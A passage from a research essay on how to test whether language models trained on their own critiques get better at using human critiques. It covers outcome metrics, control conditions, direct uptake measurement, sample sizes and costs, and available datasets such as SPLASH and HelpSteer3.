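The copy trained on human critiques shows how much improvement is possible. If it gains 3 points with human critiques and the self-trained copy gains 2, training on synthetic feedback has produced most of the possible improvement. If the first copy gains 20 points, a 2-point gain is small by comparison.

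A fifth copy, trained on the same drafts and revisions but without the critiques, would also be useful. Without it, nobody can tell whether a self-trained corrector learned from its critiques or just from practice at revising. Wang and colleagues trained a corrector without critiques on HelpSteer3, their collection of human critiques and edits.

Human critics can't write feedback fast enough for reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison between copies of the model needs supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of drafts. But reinforcement learning worked much better than fine-tuning in the social meta-learning experiments, so a null result from fine-tuning would leave open whether training with reinforcement learning transfers.

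### Two figures to report

Let the superscript $0$ stand for the base model and $T$ for a trained copy. The first figure is the change in guided revision with human critiques,

$$A_{\text{hum}}^{T} - A_{\text{hum}}^{0}.$$

The second is the change in the benefit that the model gets from those critiques,

$$\left(A_{\text{hum}}^{T} - A_{\varnothing}^{T}\right) - \left(A_{\text{hum}}^{0} - A_{\varnothing}^{0}\right).$$

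In a hypothetical example, the base model repairs 40% of the drafts alone and 60% with human critiques. After training on its own critiques, it repairs 50% alone and 68% with human critiques. Guided revision has risen by 8 points, which is transfer if the training caused it. But the benefit from critiques has fallen from 20 points to 18, so the second figure is −2. The user gets better revisions, but there is no evidence that the model has become better at using human critiques.

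Either figure can mislead on its own. The first can rise because the model uses critiques better or because it finds more bugs without them. The second can rise because the model gets worse without critiques. If training lowered the unaided rate from 40% to 30% and left the guided rate at 60%, the benefit would rise from 20 points to 30.

The second figure also has a ceiling, because a model that repairs more drafts alone leaves fewer failures for critiques to fix. In the invented example, the base model fails on 60% of the drafts without help, and human critiques fix a third of those failures (20 of 60). The trained model fails on 50%, and critiques fix 36% of those (18 of 50). The benefit fell from 20 points to 18 but rose slightly as a share of the remaining failures. If a quarter of all drafts were beyond repair for both models, the share of repairable failures that critiques fix would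 rise from 57% to 72%.

The same effect appears in real data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who tested models on planted errors. Comments that gave the fix removed about 62% of the errors that Qwen3-8B had left in place when it worked alone, and about 68% of those left by Gemini 3 Flash. Measured in points gained, Qwen, the smaller model, looks far more responsive, with about 32 points to Gemini's 9, because Gemini had few errors left to remove.

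Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing drafts that the base model repairs on its own less than half the time. They should also publish all four success rates so readers can calculate the benefit either way.

Even with four rates, researchers can't tell which skill has changed. In the simple model from earlier, $A_{\text{hum}} \approx u\,r$, where $u$ is the chance that a human critique leads the model to the error and $r$ is the chance that the model then repairs it. Suppose that $r$ is 0.8 for the base model, so $u$ is 0.75. If training leaves $r$ unchanged, $u$ has risen to 0.85, and the model has become better at following human critiques. If training raises $r$ to 0.9, $u$ is about 0.76, and nearly the whole gain comes from better repairs. To distinguish these cases, researchers could add a condition in which they measure $r$ directly by telling the model exactly where the error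 is, as Tyen and colleagues did with reasoning mistakes.

### Controls

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* includes a good example of the shuffled-feedback control, which Chen and colleagues had used on programs. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, under four conditions, with everything else kept the same. Another model scored the results.

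| Feedback given | Score after revising | Change from 72.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every answer | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The critique of this answer | 75.11 | +2.78 |

A generic critique produced more than a third of the gain, so without the controls the test would have overstated the value of the critiques. Shuffled critiques, which were written for a different answer, did slightly worse than no critique, perhaps because irrelevant advice is distracting. Comparing only against shuffled critiques would therefore slightly exaggerate the value of the right ones, so a condition with no critique is useful too.

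A critique of an unrelated task is also easy to recognise as irrelevant. A stricter control would swap critiques between two failed drafts of the same task. For the function that sums the three lowest positive numbers, one draft might forget to exclude negatives and another might sort the list in the wrong order. A corrector that uses only the general subject of a critique would respond to both critiques in the same way.

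The next control separates wording from content by rewriting critiques in a different style while keeping most of their content. A model would paraphrase the human critiques in its own tidy style and rewrite the model critiques in a human style, with loose phrasing and unfinished sentences. If the self-trained copy does badly with human critiques but well with the paraphrases, wording is the problem, and a simple fix is to paraphrase what users write before passing it to the corrector. If the paraphrases don't help, the problem is what people say or know.

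Work on code review, in which programmers comment on one another's changes, offers a precedent. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) removes irrelevant comments from a dataset and rewords the rest to be clearer, shorter and more civil. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) also uses a language model to curate review comments. Only the rewording would be suitable as a control, because removing comments changes the content.

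Rewording a critique can also change its content. In the database experiments, a worker wrote "find last name", which is ambiguous. A model that paraphrased this as "add the last name to the results" would remove the ambiguity. The paraphrasing model should therefore not see the correct answer, and people should check a sample of its paraphrases.

Some of the human critiques should be wrong, such as objections to correct drafts and misdiagnoses of faulty ones. Researchers would count how often each copy spoils a correct draft or makes the wrong repair. A copy trained with a teacher that was always right might do best on accurate critiques and worst on wrong ones, and averaging the two results would hide the difference.

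### Measuring uptake directly

Success rates can't establish uptake, so the test also needs to measure it directly. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* measures "critique adherence" by giving the task, draft, critique and revision to a judge, the open model gpt-oss-120B. The judge scores the revision from 1 to 10 on whether it addresses the critique's main requests, carries them out completely, respects their intended meaning and makes more than cosmetic changes. The judge is instructed to ignore the overall quality of the writing.

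The researchers applied this measure to 1,000 writing tasks, varying the critic and the corrector separately. When they gave the same draft and critique to a larger corrector, adherence rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. With a larger critic and the same corrector, the critiques scored higher on quality, but adherence barely changed, and in two of five comparisons it fell by about 0.2 points.

One case, the revision of a martial-arts story, suggests why. A critic with 8 billion parameters suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the corrector made most of them, scoring 8.75 for adherence. A critic four times as large proposed a redesign that linked the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending. The judge rated this critique higher, but the corrector carried out only scattered parts of it and scored 3.50. How fully a corrector follows a critique thus depends on the size of the requested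 changes. A fair test has to compare correctors on identical critiques, because otherwise a model could seem to favor human critics just because they request smaller changes.

The researchers also trained critics to suit particular correctors. The reward was higher when a critique found a real weakness, the corrector followed it and the revision improved in that respect. They used these critics to produce better revisions, trained Qwen3-8B to prefer those revisions to its drafts, and tested it on first answers. It gained 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with one trained for a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 with one trained for a small Llama model. Critics trained for other models still helped, but less. Human critics have not adapted to a particular corrector in this way, which is a good reason to test each copy with both its own critiques and human ones.

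All the critiques in this study came from models, and the researchers did not compare the adherence scores with human judgements. They compared the judge's overall scores, which combine adherence with other qualities, to scores from Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding pairs that either model scored as a tie, the two ranked pairs of revisions the same way 77.9% of the time. This agreement does not guarantee that the judge would agree with people, since the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study matched people poorly on real complaints.

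HelpSteer3, from Wang and colleagues, is useful for checking an uptake judge because it includes 3,274 answers that each have one edit that follows the critique and another by an annotator who ignored it. If a judge can't tell the two edits apart, researchers shouldn't use it to measure uptake in a transfer experiment.

### How many critiques would it take?

Suppose that one copy repairs a share $p_1$ of the drafts and another a share $p_2$. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each copy gets its own random sample of drafts, the number needed per copy is about

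$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385 drafts per copy, and distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

Testing every copy of the model on the same drafts usually takes fewer drafts than giving each copy its own, because a hard draft is hard for every copy and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when they are compared. For example, if two copies have different outcomes on 30% of the drafts, about 230 shared drafts are enough to detect a 10-point difference. Researchers also pay for each critique only once.

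Chen and colleagues paid $23 per program. At that price, 385 critiques would cost about $9,000 and 1,560 would cost about $36,000. The test set would probably cost less, because the $23 included a human repair, which isn't needed to check the result when a program comes with tests.

The change in benefit is much harder to measure, because it combines the noise in four success rates. With separate samples, detecting the 8-point rise in the invented example would take about 560 drafts per condition, and detecting the fall from 20 points to 18 would take about 18,600. The larger experiment would cost more than $400,000 even if both models shared one set of human critiques. A realistic experiment could detect a change in benefit of about 10 points, but not one of 2 points.

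Simulated critiques brought a gain of about 2 points on SPLASH, the dataset of database corrections. By the same arithmetic, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 9,000 drafts per corrector if each corrector revised a separate sample. The test had 870 drafts, but both correctors revised the same ones, which lowers the number needed.

Using more drafts doesn't remove all the randomness. Two training runs on identical data can produce different correctors, so each copy should be trained several times with different random seeds. This takes more computation but no more human work.

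### Why so few people have tried

$9,000 is small compared with the cost of much AI research, so price can't fully explain why there are so few tests. Price matters more for the copy trained on human critiques, because 2,000 training examples at $23 each would cost $46,000, and most studies of self-generated feedback are meant to avoid that expense.

Human critiques also go out of date, because they describe an older system's mistakes. The drafts in SPLASH come from a program that was among the best in June 2019, when it got about 41% of the queries in a standard test right. A current model may fix so many of those drafts without critiques that the critiques add little. The published answers may also be in its training data.

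Programs can't check the answers to many of the tasks people bring to a chatbot. Model judges are the usual substitute, but they can rate a polished revision above a corrected one. People also find revisions hard to judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators compare revisions side by side and found it prohibitively difficult, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. Even in simpler checks, the annotators couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors.

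Human evaluations therefore tend to be small. Wang and colleagues had people compare answers to 50 requests with and without their full system of critics and correctors. They excluded six requests because an annotator found both answers invalid. Of the other 44, 16 answers were better with the system, 7 were worse and 21 were about the same. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

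Simulated users are more convenient than human critics. A benchmark such as ConvCodeWorld can generate feedback on any new model's drafts for as many rounds as the researchers like. A stored human critique is out of date once the corrector has revised the draft, so tests of human feedback over several rounds need people to be available, and no two runs will be identical.

Many researchers also use critiques only to improve a model's first answers, and a test of first answers requires no critic at all.

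### Which human critiques are available?

Several public datasets could supply part of a test. The figures for Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, come from *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023).

| Dataset | Size | Way to check a revision | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLASH | 9,314 critiques of database queries | Correct query | Old errors from one program; very short critiques |
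| Chen and colleagues | 195 critiques of programs | Unit tests | Very small; annotators chose easy repairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Critiques of 81,642 chatbot answers, 14,461 of them edited | Human edit for comparison | No single right answer; uniform style |
| Chromium reviews | 2,994 comments acted on, 800 not | Programmer's own response | Critiques of human code |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 1,000 complaints from real chats | Model judge | Judge agrees poorly with people |

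SPLASH has the best way to check answers, because every question has a known correct query. Elgohary and colleagues had other workers paraphrase each critique, so about half of the 9,314 critiques are rewordings. This helps with the control on wording, because researchers can measure how much a corrector's success varies between two human versions of the same critique. But it also means that the 962 test items carry less information than 962 independent drafts would, since they contain only 506 different questions and 325 different faulty queries.

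In a sample of 200 SPLASH critiques, 81.5% described the whole repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% restated the question. One question asked for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, but the draft query searched for racing circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011. The worker wrote only "You should use races table." Incomplete critiques like this one would be the most revealing in a test of transfer, but most of SPLASH tests whether a corrector can carry out complete instructions.

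HelpSteer3 is much larger and covers a wider range of requests, including 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. However, every critique had to begin with a fixed phrase rating how helpful the answer is. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three critiques of each answer that agreed most, and excluded answers from the editing stage if most annotators considered them perfect or useless. These choices make good training data but remove much of the disagreement and error that a corrector would meet in practice. The annotators did not record which critiques they had used in an edit, so a language model inferred this from their summaries of the changes.

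Code-review comments are useful because professionals wrote them during real work. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) describes CodeReviewer, a dataset that matches code and a reviewer's comment with the programmer's next version. The dataset leaves out cases where several comments led to one revision or one comment led to several, which simplifies the task but removes a common feature of real reviews.

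The link between comment and revision is often unreliable. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reports that about 25% of the examples inspected in datasets of this kind were noise, even after cleaning. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), about 5% of the comments in CodeReviewer's revision data contain only replacement code, which a corrector could copy without understanding any criticism. Tests are also of limited help. In the data that *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* examined, 80% of the comments concerned refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A program should pass the same tests before and after refactoring, so passing them doesn't show whether the corrector acted on the comment.

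Chromium's code review tool came closer to recording whether programmers acted on a comment, because they could click "Done" after dealing with it. The 800 comments they did not act on could supply realistic examples of unhelpful criticism, though programmers may also ignore good advice. The larger problem is that all these reviews address code written by people, and models may make different kinds of mistakes.

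The complaints in real chats are the only critiques in the table that ordinary users wrote without being asked. A model filtered them for relevance to other users, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. Most of these complaints have no known right answer, so they are better suited to measuring uptake, with human judges, than success.

Licences are not a major obstacle for the two largest datasets. HelpSteer3 has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows reuse with credit. Yan and colleagues list SPLASH under CC BY-SA 4.0, which also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. The chats come from a collection of separate datasets, so their licence terms may vary.

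For a first test, a few hundred new critiques would probably be more useful than any of these datasets. A current model could write programs for new tasks with hidden tests. People could then criticise the programs that fail, seeing only what a user would: the request, the program and what it does when they run it. SPLASH could serve as a cheap second test, using only the drafts that the base model can't repair without a critique.
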